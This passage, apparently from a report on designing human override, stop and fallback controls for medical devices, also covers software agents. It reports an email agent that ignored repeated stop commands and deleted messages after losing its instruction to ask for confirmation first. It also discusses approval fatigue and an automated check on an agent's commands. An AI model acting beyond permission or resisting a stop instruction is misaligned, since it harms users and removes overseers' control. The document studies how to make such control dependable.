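| Responses | "Examined: sepsis suspected", "Examined: sepsis not suspected", "Cannot go now" and "No examination needed" |
| Default | No answer is preselected. An alert unopened after 5 minutes goes to a named colleague. If nobody has recorded an examination after 15 minutes, the nurse in charge is told. |
| Editing | The nurse can correct a wrong reading, and the system recalculates the score. She cannot change the threshold. |
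| Effort | Both "Examined" answers take one tap and need a set of observations taken since the alert. |
| Reason | Only "No examination needed" requires one, from a list: already treated for sepsis, left the ward, or care plan rules out treatment. |
| Reversal | The nurse can change her answer at any time. The log keeps the original. |
| Who is told | The doctor receives suspected cases with the nurse's findings. The next nurse sees the status of every alert. Ward managers see totals without names. |
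| What happens next | After "sepsis not suspected", the system stays quiet for 6 hours unless readings worsen. A new alert states what has changed. |
| Hospital's duties | Provide cover for "Cannot go now", set no target for agreeing with the system, and review missed sepsis and unnecessary treatment alike |

The six-hour period is a placeholder. Clinicians would have to set the actual period using data from past patients, because too long a silence could hide a slow deterioration that isn't visible in any single reading, and too short a silence would bring back the repeats.

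Suppose the alert arrives while the nurse is dealing with the emergency in bed 3. She taps "Cannot go now", which doesn't require a reason, and her colleague examines the patient in bed 12. He records new observations, attributes a mild fever to surgery the day before, and taps "Examined: sepsis not suspected". The system does not call the doctor. At 06:00 the patient's blood pressure drops, and a new alert reads: "Blood pressure has fallen since the examination at 04:10. Examine again by 06:15."

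Requiring new observations adds little work, because the nurse would take them during an examination anyway, and they are better evidence of a bedside visit than a ticked box. A nurse could still enter invented numbers. If she has time to reach only one of two patients, the form gives her a reason to invent numbers for the other, and the hospital can fix that only by adding another nurse.

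## Designing the control that stops a system in action

A false sepsis alert can stay on a screen for ten minutes without harming anyone, but a system that acts on its own can cause harm before anyone responds. Suppose the hospital also has a pump that delivers a drug to keep a patient's blood pressure up. Software adjusts the infusion rate, using readings from a sensor, to keep the pressure on target. If the sensor slips and reads too low, the pump gives more and more of a drug the patient does not need.

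Stopping the pump is harder than rejecting advice. The drug already in the blood keeps raising the pressure after the motor stops, and cutting the flow to zero could be as dangerous as the overdose. Other systems are dangerous to stop halfway through a task. For example, a surgical robot that halts after cutting a blood vessel but before sealing it leaves the patient bleeding.

### The safe state

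The safe state, in which a stopped system causes no unacceptable harm, differs between systems. For an X-ray machine, it is "off". For the blood pressure pump, it is probably the steady rate from before the sensor slipped, with an alarm to bring someone to the bedside. That rate is safe only for a while, because the patient's needs will change.

The manufacturer has to define the safe state for each kind of patient and each stage of the action, and work out how long that state remains safe. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), non-binding guidance on devices that adjust treatment based on measurements of the patient, notes that safe mitigations differ between patient populations, environments and clinical workflows. A company that fits a stop button without this analysis would struggle to show that its product halts in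 a safe state, as the EU AI Act requires.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines, defines three stop categories. JVL, a maker of electric motors, explains them in a product manual, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* gives a robot manufacturer's version. The standard does not cover medical devices, so the medical counterparts below are only comparisons.

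| Stop category | What happens | Medical counterpart | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | An X-ray tube loses power and the beam ends | Moving parts carry on under their own momentum |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then power goes off | A motorised patient table slows down, locks and switches off | Stopping takes longer and needs working controls |
| 2 | The machine stops under control, and power stays on | A surgical robot arm holds its instrument still inside the patient | The machine could move again unexpectedly |

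Cutting a machine's power does not always stop it immediately. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep people out of the area while a machine coasts to a halt. A category 1 stop can be quicker because the motors brake the machine before their power is removed. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for an industrial robot controller, describes one in which the controller removes power after about one second. An arm moving at one metre per second that slowed evenly to a stop over that second would still travel half a metre.

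The blood pressure pump needs a stop closest to category 2. The software should stop adjusting the dose, but the motor must keep running, because the patient still needs the drug.

An emergency stop on machinery must be category 0 or 1. According to JVL, the manufacturer chooses the category through a risk assessment, and the emergency stop must override all other functions in every mode. Medical manufacturers should adopt the override rule but not the two categories, because both end with the power off, and a patient on a ventilator needs it to stay powered.

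Restarting needs as much care as stopping. Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* gives stop commands priority over start commands and warns that resetting a stop must not create a hazard. When the nurse restarts the blood pressure pump, it should not return to the excessive rate it had reached or deliver extra drug to make up for the time it was stopped.

### The time budget

A stop control is useful only if someone can operate it before the patient comes to harm. The manufacturer can check this by adding up the time each stage takes:

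detection + noticing + understanding + action + system delay < time to harm

Suppose that the patient's blood pressure becomes dangerous 120 seconds after the sensor slips. The times below are invented.

| Stage | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software compares the sensor with a second signal and sounds an alarm | 20 |
| Noticing | The nurse hears the alarm, leaves another patient and reaches the pump | 40 |
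| Understanding | She works out that the sensor has failed and the patient's pressure has not fallen | 30 |
| Action | She unlocks the screen, presses "stop" and confirms | 10 |
| System delay | The pump returns to its earlier rate and the excess drug begins to wear off | 30 |
| **Total** | | **130** |

The nurse is 10 seconds too late even though she makes no mistake. If a test had her stand beside the pump and press "stop" when asked, it would measure only the 10 seconds the action takes, and the control would seem excellent.

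The company can reduce the total or give the nurse more time.

| Design change | Total time | Time to harm | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a physical stop button that needs no unlocking (action takes 2 seconds) | 122 | 120 | −2 |
| Send the alarm to the nurse's phone as well (noticing takes 25) | 115 | 120 | 5 |
| Name the fault and the remedy on the screen (understanding takes 10) | 110 | 120 | 10 |
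| Make all three changes | 87 | 120 | 33 |
| Limit how fast the pump can raise the dose, so that harm takes twice as long | 130 | 240 | 110 |
| Have the pump return to its earlier rate when it detects the fault | 50 | 120 | 70 |

A faster button alone would not let the nurse stop the pump in time, because pressing "stop" was already the quickest stage. Limiting the dose increase gives her the most time, but the pump would also respond more slowly if the patient's blood pressure really fell.

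If the software returns to the earlier rate automatically, the nurse does not have to handle the urgent part of the response, but this works only for faults the software detects. A more sensitive detector would catch more faults but also produce more false alarms. Nurses could then develop alert fatigue and respond more slowly, losing some of the seconds gained by earlier detection.

The time budget also has to cover slow responses. Suppose one nurse in ten takes 100 seconds to reach the original pump, bringing her total to 190 seconds. A faster button and a clearer message would reduce that to 162 seconds, still too long. The dose limit would leave her 50 seconds to spare. The company should therefore measure how long each person takes from the start of the fault to the end of the danger, and compare the slower results with the time to harm. Adding the slowest times for every stage would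 be too pessimistic, since few people are slow at all of them.

The designer also has to allow for delays in the equipment and the patient. FDA asks manufacturers of closed-loop devices to consider how long the sensor takes to register a change, the pump takes to start, and the patient's body takes to respond.

### Fallback and return to manual control

A closed-loop device, such as an automated insulin pump, measures the patient, calculates a dose, delivers it and measures again, without anyone approving each adjustment. IEC 60601-1-10 is the standard for developing such controllers, and FDA recommends that manufacturers follow it or an equivalent method. In the standard, **fallback mode** is the mode a device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation.

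An invented example shows why choosing a fallback mode is difficult. A man with type 1 diabetes has a programmed background rate of 1 unit of insulin per hour. After a late meal his glucose rises, and the algorithm increases the rate to 3 units per hour. At 1 a.m. the sensor fails, and he sleeps until 7 a.m.

| Fallback mode | Insulin over 6 hours | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at the last rate | 18 units | His glucose could fall dangerously low while he sleeps |
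| Stop delivering insulin | 0 units | His glucose rises, and hours without insulin can make him seriously ill |
| Return to the background rate | 6 units | His glucose may stay high after the meal, but the danger develops more slowly |

The background rate is the best of these options if it is still right for him. If he has lost weight and now needs only half as much insulin, even 6 units would be too much. He may not have noticed that the setting was out of date, because the algorithm had been correcting for it every day. The device could compare the programmed rate with the average rate the algorithm has recently used, and prompt him to review the setting if the two differ.

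The man also needs to know which mode the device is in. If he thinks the algorithm is still working, he may eat breakfast and expect it to deal with the rise in glucose. FDA calls this risk mode confusion and recommends that the interface show the current mode, any change of mode, and the conditions for entering and leaving each mode. It defines exit criteria as information that the device gives the user when an automated mode ends, such as the patient's state, the device's state, and how much treatment the patient has received.

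For the insulin pump, a useful handover message might read: "Automatic control stopped at 01:00. Sensor failed. Rate changed from 3 units per hour to 1. Check your glucose with a finger-prick test." The screen should also show the last reading and its time, so the user does not mistake an old reading for a new one.

Long periods of successful automation can make the handover harder. The FDA warns that users may monitor the device less carefully, lose track of the patient's condition, and forget skills that the automation normally replaces. The man may not have calculated an insulin dose himself for a year. In *Human Factors Considerations for AI-Enabled Products*, human factors consultants Wiklund and Henry (2025) therefore recommend clear methods of recovery and handover. They also recommend "graceful degradation", in which a device loses functions gradually instead of failing all at once,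 and want manufacturers' use-related risk analysis to include cases where people intervene late or not at all.

Because such errors may appear only in realistic use, FDA recommends that clinical studies record how users respond when faults occur and the device enters a fallback mode. Its guidance has no specific recommendations for machine learning, so a company whose insulin algorithm learns from data should discuss the algorithm's design and testing with the agency.

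### The 737 MAX and an assumption about pilots

Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners show how a safety assessment can go wrong when it assumes that people will respond promptly. The system involved, MCAS, was conventional automation without AI. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assessment of it in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down during manual flight by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, a high reading from either of two sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it completely, they had to move two cutout switches, after which they had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

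Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement, counter it immediately and follow a memorised procedure. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Its engineers had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, where the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. On the real flights, that failure also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

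| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first accident | Used the cutout switches, turned them back, saw the problem return and used them again | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes with the control-wheel switches | All 189 people on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Apparently used the cutout switches but still had to hold the nose up by force; later apparently turned them back | All 157 people on board died |

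The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots' response. It recommended that the US aviation regulator require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to change designs, procedures or training where necessary. It also called for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action. The NTSB relied on the preliminary accident reports, but its criticism of Boeing's testing before the accidents did not depend on the investigations' final findings.

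Boeing had budgeted almost no time for noticing and understanding the problem. The hospital pump's designer could make the same mistake. A slipped sensor might trigger alarms for low blood pressure, a high dose and a poor signal at once. If sorting them out took the nurse 60 seconds instead of 30, the total would rise from 130 to 160 seconds. The designer should list every alarm the fault could trigger before estimating how long the nurse needs.

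The Ethiopian flight also shows that halting a system does not always bring it to a safe state. The cutout switches disconnected the motor but left the stabiliser in a position that kept pushing the nose down. On the Lion Air accident flight, the control-wheel switches worked each time, but MCAS then started again, on average at least once every 18 seconds. Of the three crews, only the one on the earlier Lion Air flight handled the failure successfully, which is a poor reason to rely on human response.

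### Approving, interrupting and undoing a software agent's actions

A software agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using other programs, for example to send messages or change files. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to cancel one clinic's appointments for next Tuesday. The agent misreads the request and starts to cancel all 200 of the clinic's Tuesday appointments. The clerk in charge could prevent or limit the damage at several points.

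An approval step lets the clerk catch a mistake before the agent acts, for example by showing her "Cancel 200 appointments on 10 dates". Interruption stops the agent partway through. If it cancels two appointments a second and she takes 45 seconds to notice and stop it, 90 appointments are already lost. Pausing for a check after the first ten would limit the loss to ten.

**Undoing** happens after the system has acted. The clerk can restore the bookings, but she cannot unsend text messages to patients, and other people may have taken the freed appointments. If the system held the messages and the appointments for 15 minutes, she would have time to reverse the whole action. Designers can often build this kind of delay into software, but a drug cannot be taken back once it is in the patient's blood.

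Much of the evidence on how people use such controls comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's February 2026 study of usage data, in which new users let the agent work without approval for each step in about 20% of sessions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of the same study, reports a share of over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

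The figures are consistent with users moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. They do not measure whether users interrupted in time. Interruptions may also have increased simply because someone who no longer sees approval requests has to interrupt the agent to object. According to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, the default at the time was manual approval of every action, so part of the trend may come from some users changing a setting that did not suit them.

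Later data suggest that manual approval is a weak safeguard when requests are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Most individual actions are probably harmless, and people may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Even so, a plan gives users more to judge than a single command does, and the appointment clerk is more likely to notice "10 dates" in a plan than in the 87th of 200 requests.

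Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

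An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so in this experiment, asking a person to approve every command as well would have stopped only about 5% of the commands the check missed.

The experiment has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in reducing interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a developer would. The 89% figure also doesn't measure how often the check blocks harmless commands, so a useless check that blocked every command would score 100%.

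In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its plans. Auto mode includes a check that aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent falls back to manual approval. Like the fallback mode of a medical device, this may hand control to someone who has not been paying attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

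### A stop instruction that failed

A user who notices a problem may still be unable to stop an agent. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to ask for confirmation before acting, but in February 2026 it began deleting messages. In a post quoted in PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*, she wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

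According to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*, the agent kept going despite repeated commands to stop, and Yue had to end it on the computer where it was running. She said it had lost her original instruction during context compaction, in which an agent condenses earlier text to save space. The database describes an attempt to delete emails, whereas the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry, reports that hundreds were deleted. The accounts rely on what Yue reported, and none includes an independent technical investigation.

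Version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw added stop phrases such as "stop agent" and "please stop", and began accepting "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" with its exclamation marks, according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes do not mention Yue's case. The software still requires "strict standalone matching", which appears to mean that the phrase must be the whole message. If so, "please stop" would work, but "please stop deleting my emails" might not.

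An industrial emergency stop overrides every other function, and a software agent needs a similar control. The control should work without relying on the AI model to read and follow a message, and a person in a hurry should not have to remember the right phrase to use it. It should be available on every device the user can instruct the agent from. It should also cancel queued actions. Otherwise the agent may, for example, stop planning new deletions while another program carries out those already in the queue.

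### Requirements for intervening without shutting down

Emergency stops often create extra work, since someone has to restart the system afterwards. Herrmann argues that people may avoid them for this reason and let a faulty process continue. The temporary intervention he recommends avoids the restart because the system stays active in the background.

His example is the emergency braking system in a truck. It may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers switch it off and later forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the system briefly and signalled when it was active again would avoid that error.

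Herrmann sets out seven requirements for such controls. The table applies them to the blood pressure pump and the appointment agent.

| Requirement | Blood pressure pump | Appointment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Give users the information they need to decide whether and how to intervene, without relying on memory | Show the current rate, the earlier rate and the suspected fault | Show what the agent has cancelled and what comes next |
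| Make clear when an intervention starts and ends, and who is in control | Show "Manual control" on the pump and at the nurses' station | Tell everyone who uses the booking system that the agent has paused |
| Make the controls quick to reach and easy to use | Fit a physical button | Show a stop button on both phone and computer |
| Let users end an intervention quickly and undo its effects | Offer a return to automatic control once the sensor works | Restore cancelled bookings together |
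| Record interventions and their effects | Log the time, the rates and the nurse's comment | Log each cancellation and the clerk's reason for stopping |
| Offer different kinds of intervention | Hold the rate, change it by hand or set a new target | Pause, correct the dates or cancel the task |
| Let users intervene separately in sensing, deciding and acting | Ignore the faulty sensor but keep the pump running | Correct the clinic list without changing the agent's permissions |

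The requirements are plausible but untested. Herrmann says that no empirical studies have derived such requirements and that he knows of no complete interface designed this way. The controls are also hard to test in experiments because they are meant for rare problems that nobody can fully anticipate. Offering every kind of intervention could make an emergency worse, since the nurse with 120 seconds to act needs one obvious button more than a choice of settings.

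Automatic resumption should also be limited to cases where the user paused a working system. A truck driver suspends a working brake system because of a brief traffic situation, so the system can reasonably resume when the situation has passed. MCAS resumed after five seconds while the sensor fault was still present, and the pilots had to counteract it again. On the blood pressure pump, "Pause adjustments for 5 minutes" can therefore end automatically when a nurse has finished moving the patient, but "Stop: suspected fault" should hold the safe rate until someone has checked the sensor and chosen to restart automatic control.

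## Testing whether users can interpret, override and stop the system

A company has to show in the summative evaluation, the final test with users, that the intended users can work safely with its display, override and stop control. For an infusion pump, this test mainly shows whether people enter the right numbers, but for an AI device it also has to show what they do when the output is wrong.

### How to run the test

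FDA described the test procedure in its 2016 human factors guidance, and Emergo by UL reports that the August 2026 revision did not fundamentally change it. Participants should represent the intended users and perform every critical task. They should use the final interface, including its labels and instructions, in realistic conditions. If a company skips formative testing and finds design flaws at this stage, FDA considers the test only a formative evaluation.

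The company recruits at least 15 people from each distinct user population. The sepsis alert has three populations (ward nurses, on-call doctors and the people who set the threshold), so its test needs at least 45 participants. Each group should include beginners as well as experts, because inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions in Dratsch's mammography experiment. The company's employees should not take part, since they could bias the results. For a US submission, participants should live in the United States, because clinical practice and units of measurement may differ elsewhere.

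Training should match what real users will receive. If hospitals will show nurses a 20-minute video, a half-day course with the company's best trainer would make the test invalid. FDA also wants some time to pass between training and testing. An hour is sometimes enough, but a day or more is better when forgetting is a risk. The sepsis company should choose the longer gap, because nurses will probably remember after an hour that three in four alerts are false but may have forgotten months later.

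The setting should include anything that could affect use, such as dim light, other alarms and interruptions. Participants work without help. They can consult the manual if real users would have it, but nobody tells them to read it. FDA does not accept "thinking aloud" in this test, because people do not normally work that way. Thinking aloud would be especially misleading for an AI output, since a nurse who has to explain why she believes an alert may examine it more critically than usual.

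The researchers watch for errors, close calls, repeated attempts and signs of confusion, and judge success by definitions the company wrote beforehand. They time a task only if speed matters to the patient, as it does for an examination due within 15 minutes.

After the simulated work, the researchers ask questions that test understanding. These should be open and neutral, such as "What does this message tell you about the patient?" or "What does it mean if a patient has no alert?" A question like "Would you examine this patient before treating him?" gives away the answer. In the final interview, the researchers ask about the device as a whole and then about each error, which some participants will not know they made.

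In Appendix D of its 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, FDA discusses usability testing for products that do not need a full validation report. A company can choose another method if it justifies the choice and sets the protocol and analysis plan in advance. FDA expects users to have more trouble interpreting a model when they have little training in doing so or must act urgently, and when the model has no evident biological mechanism or keeps changing through updates. A sepsis alert is urgent, so a test that gave nurses unlimited time would leave out one of the main difficulties.

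### Finding the cause of each error

After the test, the company works out why each error happened and whether a change to the interface could prevent it. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, which closely resembles the sepsis alert, a user does not respond to a warning that a device is overheating because the device has given repeated false alarms. FDA lists three possible remedies: reducing the false alarms, emphasising the warning in the manual and covering the problem in training. It expects a further validation test of each.

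Some errors remain after reasonable changes. In another FDA example, several people testing a blood glucose meter do not disinfect the finger before pricking it. They have read the warning and know the risk, but say that disinfecting first is "just not how I do it". FDA would accept the remaining risk because further changes to the interface would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the danger of infection.

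A company should not use the same argument to dismiss a nurse's error as an unavoidable habit when she says "I always ignore these alerts". Her habit may come from the alert's false positives, which the company can reduce, whereas the finger-pricking habit does not come from the meter.

The test itself can also cause errors. FDA describes a participant who does not check a component's expiry date because he assumes the test staff would not hand him an expired one. The company may label this a "test artifact" and leave the design unchanged. If it labels many errors this way, however, the simulation was probably too unrealistic, and FDA says the company may need to repeat the test in more realistic conditions.

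### What 15 participants can show

Suppose all 15 nurses complete a task correctly. Let *p* be the true share of nurses who would make an error. If the nurses' results are independent, the chance that none of the 15 makes the error is (1 − *p*)¹⁵. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

A test with no errors is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 18%, which is weak reassurance for a task where a mistake can kill someone.

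The same reasoning shows how often a test would reveal a known error rate. If 10% of nurses would make the error, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.21 = 0.79

so about one test in five would miss it completely.

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error among 15 people | Among 60 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 45% |
| 5% | 54% | 95% |
| 10% | 79% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 96% | Almost 100% |

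To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the company would need 299 participants and no errors.

Giving each nurse more alerts does not fully solve the problem. If 15 nurses respond to four alerts each, the company has 60 decisions but only 15 people. Suppose one nurse in ten always dismisses this kind of alert and the others never do. A sample of 15 then has a 21% chance of including no habitual dismissers, however many alerts each nurse sees.

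FDA chose 15 participants as a practical minimum, citing a 2003 study by Faulkner in which 60 people with varying computer experience tested a piece of software. Groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%. Groups of five averaged 86% but sometimes found only 55%, while groups of 30 averaged less than two percentage points more than groups of 15. The study supports 15 as an efficient number for finding interface problems, but it covered only one piece of software, and errors of judgement about an AI output may be harder to find.

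FDA says the test is mainly qualitative and is not meant to measure how often errors occur. Even with 1,000 participants, the error rate in the test would not match the rate on a ward, because the company chooses unusually dangerous situations and fits them into a single session. But the test can show how an error happens. If one nurse reads "not monitored" as "no concerns", the company has found a flaw that other nurses could encounter, although it can't reliably estimate how many will from one error among 15 participants.

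Identifying the causes of errors also gives better evidence that a redesign has worked. In another invented FDA example, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient because the screen confuses them. Two others report the same confusion but don't make the error. The company redesigns the screen, and in the repeat test nobody makes the error or reports confusion.

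If each test had 15 participants, the fall from three errors to none would not be convincing by itself. Even if the redesign had changed nothing, all three errors would fall in the first group by chance about 11% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the company identified the confusing part of the screen, changed it and heard no more complaints about it.

### A test of the sepsis alert

The following design is invented. Each nurse works a three-hour simulated shift with eight patients, played by actors or manikins. The nurse receives 12 alerts, three true and nine false, to match the real ward, where 25% of alerts are correct. The test also includes patients whose sepsis the system misses.

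The company should take most of the seeded errors (the false alerts and missed cases) from the system's actual mistakes on past patients, because errors an engineer makes up may be too easy or too hard to notice. The test also needs true alerts, because a nurse could avoid every unnecessary treatment by dismissing every alert. Before the test, independent clinicians agree on the right response to each case.

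| Event | What the nurse must do to succeed |
|---|---|
| True alert while she is dealing with an emergency | Choose "Cannot go now", so that a colleague examines the patient |
| Alert for a patient already on treatment for sepsis | Choose "No examination needed" and give the correct reason |
| Six false alerts in a row | Examine each patient, record "sepsis not suspected" and request no treatment |
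| True alert straight after those six | Examine the patient within 15 minutes and report suspected sepsis |
| False alert caused by a mistyped temperature of 93°C | Correct the reading |
| Patient who deteriorates without an alert | Notice the change during routine observations and call the doctor |
| "Not monitored" beside a woman who has just given birth | Continue routine observations and, when asked, explain that the system has not assessed her |
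| Two false alerts after a fault assigns readings to the wrong beds | Suspend the alerts within 10 minutes and tell the other staff |
| Patient who deteriorates while the alerts are off | Recognise the signs and call the doctor |

The tests in the last two rows cover the stop and the fallback. The alert only advises, so stopping it cannot interrupt a treatment, but staff still need a way to suspend it when its data are wrong. In the test, nobody tells the nurse about the fault, because recognising it is part of the task. A test of the blood pressure pump should likewise begin when the sensor slips and end when the pump reaches a safe rate, with a limit of 120 seconds.

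In a separate test for the doctors, a researcher playing the nurse phones them about several patients. Some have true alerts, others have false ones, and in one case nobody has examined the patient yet. A doctor passes that case by asking for an examination before ordering antibiotics. For their test, the people who set the threshold choose and enter one for the short-stay ward, then state how many true, false and missed alerts to expect per 1,000 patients.

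FDA does not judge this test by a permitted number of errors. The company should investigate every failure on a critical task, even if only one person fails. The alert fails the test if a practical change to the interface could prevent or reduce an error that might cause serious harm. The company must then make the change and test the affected tasks again. If it cannot practically reduce the remaining errors, it must show that the alert's benefits outweigh them.

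The company may also want to set a numerical limit for its most dangerous errors. Suppose it decides that no more than 10% of doctors may start antibiotics because of an alert alone. Fifteen correct responses would not be enough, because the upper limit on the error rate would still be 18%. The company would need to test 29 doctors with no errors (0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05), 46 with one error or 61 with two. The company chooses the 10% limit itself and would need to justify it clinically. This part of the test estimates a rate, so the company should report it separately from the search for causes.

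### Why participants are more watchful than staff

The main weakness of this design is that it presents far too many errors in a short time. If patients on the real ward stay for five days on average, 1,000 patients occupy a nurse's eight beds for 625 days, or 1,250 shifts of 12 hours. During those shifts, the system gives 189 alerts and misses 12 patients with sepsis.

| | On the ward | In the test |
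|---|---|---|
| Alerts | One in about 7 shifts | 12 in three hours |
| Sepsis that the working system misses | One in about 104 shifts | One in three hours |

In a test, the company can keep the realistic mix of true and false alerts, but it cannot reproduce months in which nothing goes wrong. A nurse in the test also knows that researchers are watching her and probably expects a trick. But by her hundredth ordinary shift, she may have stopped looking for sepsis that the system has not flagged.

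In Anthropic's experiment on approval requests, testers caught dangerous commands less often later in a session, which suggests that the effect could be large. Each tester faced only one such command, and a test that presented ten in the first ten minutes would probably have produced a much better result. The testers were not clinicians, but the company should not assume that nurses wouldn't lose attention in the same way.

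An artificial setting can also make people less careful. The participant who ignored the expiry date trusted the test staff to provide usable components. A nurse might ignore an odd reading because she thinks it is a mistake in the simulation. The company can learn this in the interview but cannot reliably correct for it.

The company can reduce the problem by giving each participant only one missed case, late in a long, uneventful session. This is more realistic but yields much less data. With 29 nurses, the company would get 29 decisions on missed cases, rather than the 87 it would get from three per session. The company could also show the case early to half the nurses and late to the rest. If the late group missed it more often, the company would know that attention falls even within a single shift.

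Because nurses in a test expect a trick, the company learns more from a failure than from a success. If five of 15 overlook the deteriorating patient, nurses on the ward will probably do no better. If all 15 notice her, the company knows that nurses can notice such patients with this interface, but not whether they will still do so after a year of reliable alerts.

### Comparison with a reader study

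A reader study compares how accurately users judge recorded cases with and without the AI. For the sepsis alert, 20 doctors might review 200 patients' records under both conditions, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. That would give 8,000 decisions, enough to estimate sensitivity and specificity much more precisely than a usability test could.

FDA's 2025 draft names reader studies as one way to validate an AI device's output and gives general advice on diagnostic studies. Doctors in the study should not know the true diagnoses, and the people who establish those diagnoses should not see the device's results. The company should set its acceptance criteria in advance, base them on confidence intervals, and account for repeated observations of the same patient. The 8,000 decisions come from only 200 patients and 20 doctors, so treating them as independent would make the results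 look more precise than they are.

FDA also warns about software that rejects poor-quality data before it makes a prediction. Some of the rejected cases may simply be difficult, so leaving them out makes the device look more accurate. If the sepsis system gives "no assessment" for 30 of the 200 patients, the company should report how doctors performed on those 30 too.

A reader study can show whether the AI improves decisions, but it tests the alert outside its normal setting. The doctors already have the record open, so the study cannot show whether nurses would notice the alert on a noisy ward or find the control that suspends it. Even if every nurse uses the interface correctly, the alerts may lead to no better decisions than nurses and doctors would make without them.

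A company could therefore need both kinds of evidence. In *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, Henry and Forton (2026) read the draft as suggesting that some manufacturers should compare people using the AI with people using a similar device without it. They also want usability tests to check whether users recognise when to question or override an output.

Reader studies also make participants more watchful than they would be in a clinic, because researchers usually include a higher proportion of patients with the disease. Comparing results with and without AI is fairer than looking at either result alone, since both conditions use the same cases, but the size of the benefit may still differ on a ward.

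### Early live evaluation and DECIDE-AI

The next step, between laboratory tests and large clinical trials, is to let a small number of clinicians use the system with real patients. In 2022, an international group of researchers published DECIDE-AI, a reporting checklist for such early studies of AI decision support. Following the checklist does not mean that a device has passed a test.

DECIDE-AI asks researchers to describe who uses the system and how it fits into their work. It also asks them to report how often users agreed with the system's recommendations, what errors and safety problems occurred, and how they evaluated usability, including any learning curve. For the sepsis alert, a report might show that nurses examined 90% of flagged patients in the first month but only 60% in the third, a decline that a three-hour simulation could not detect.

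A live study has real alert rates, interruptions and consequences, but researchers cannot ethically withhold a true alert to see whether a nurse notices the sepsis anyway. They have to wait for the system to make mistakes. In a pilot with 250 patients, the system would be expected to miss only three cases of sepsis (12 ÷ 4), and the researchers would need the final diagnoses to identify them. FDA adds that people in clinical studies usually receive different training and closer supervision than ordinary users, so even a live study may overestimate later performance.

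The three methods answer different questions:

| | Summative evaluation | Reader study | Early live evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can users perform critical tasks safely, and why do they fail? | Are users more accurate with the AI? | What happens when clinicians use it with patients? |
| Cases | Simulated, with seeded errors | Recorded, with known diagnoses | New patients, with natural errors |
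| Main result | Causes of errors | Sensitivity and specificity with and without AI | Use, safety problems and changes in work |
| Can test the stop control? | Yes, with a planned fault | No, in most designs | Only if a fault occurs or staff hold a drill |
| Main weakness | Unusual watchfulness | Missing workplace | Few serious errors to study |

FDA's draft suggests combining elements of these methods for complex devices, with a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next. The sepsis company could interview nurses soon after a sample of alerts, then compare their answers with the patients' diagnoses. It should complete the simulated test first to avoid exposing patients to faults it could have found with actors.

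The FDA is considering a wider range of evidence for devices based on generative AI, which can accept open-ended questions and answer similar ones differently. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a two-stage proposal from August 2026. The company would first assess the device's knowledge, safety and communication outside the clinic, then confirm its performance in clinical or similar conditions. The second stage could use past patient data, interactions with standardised patients or a prospective study.

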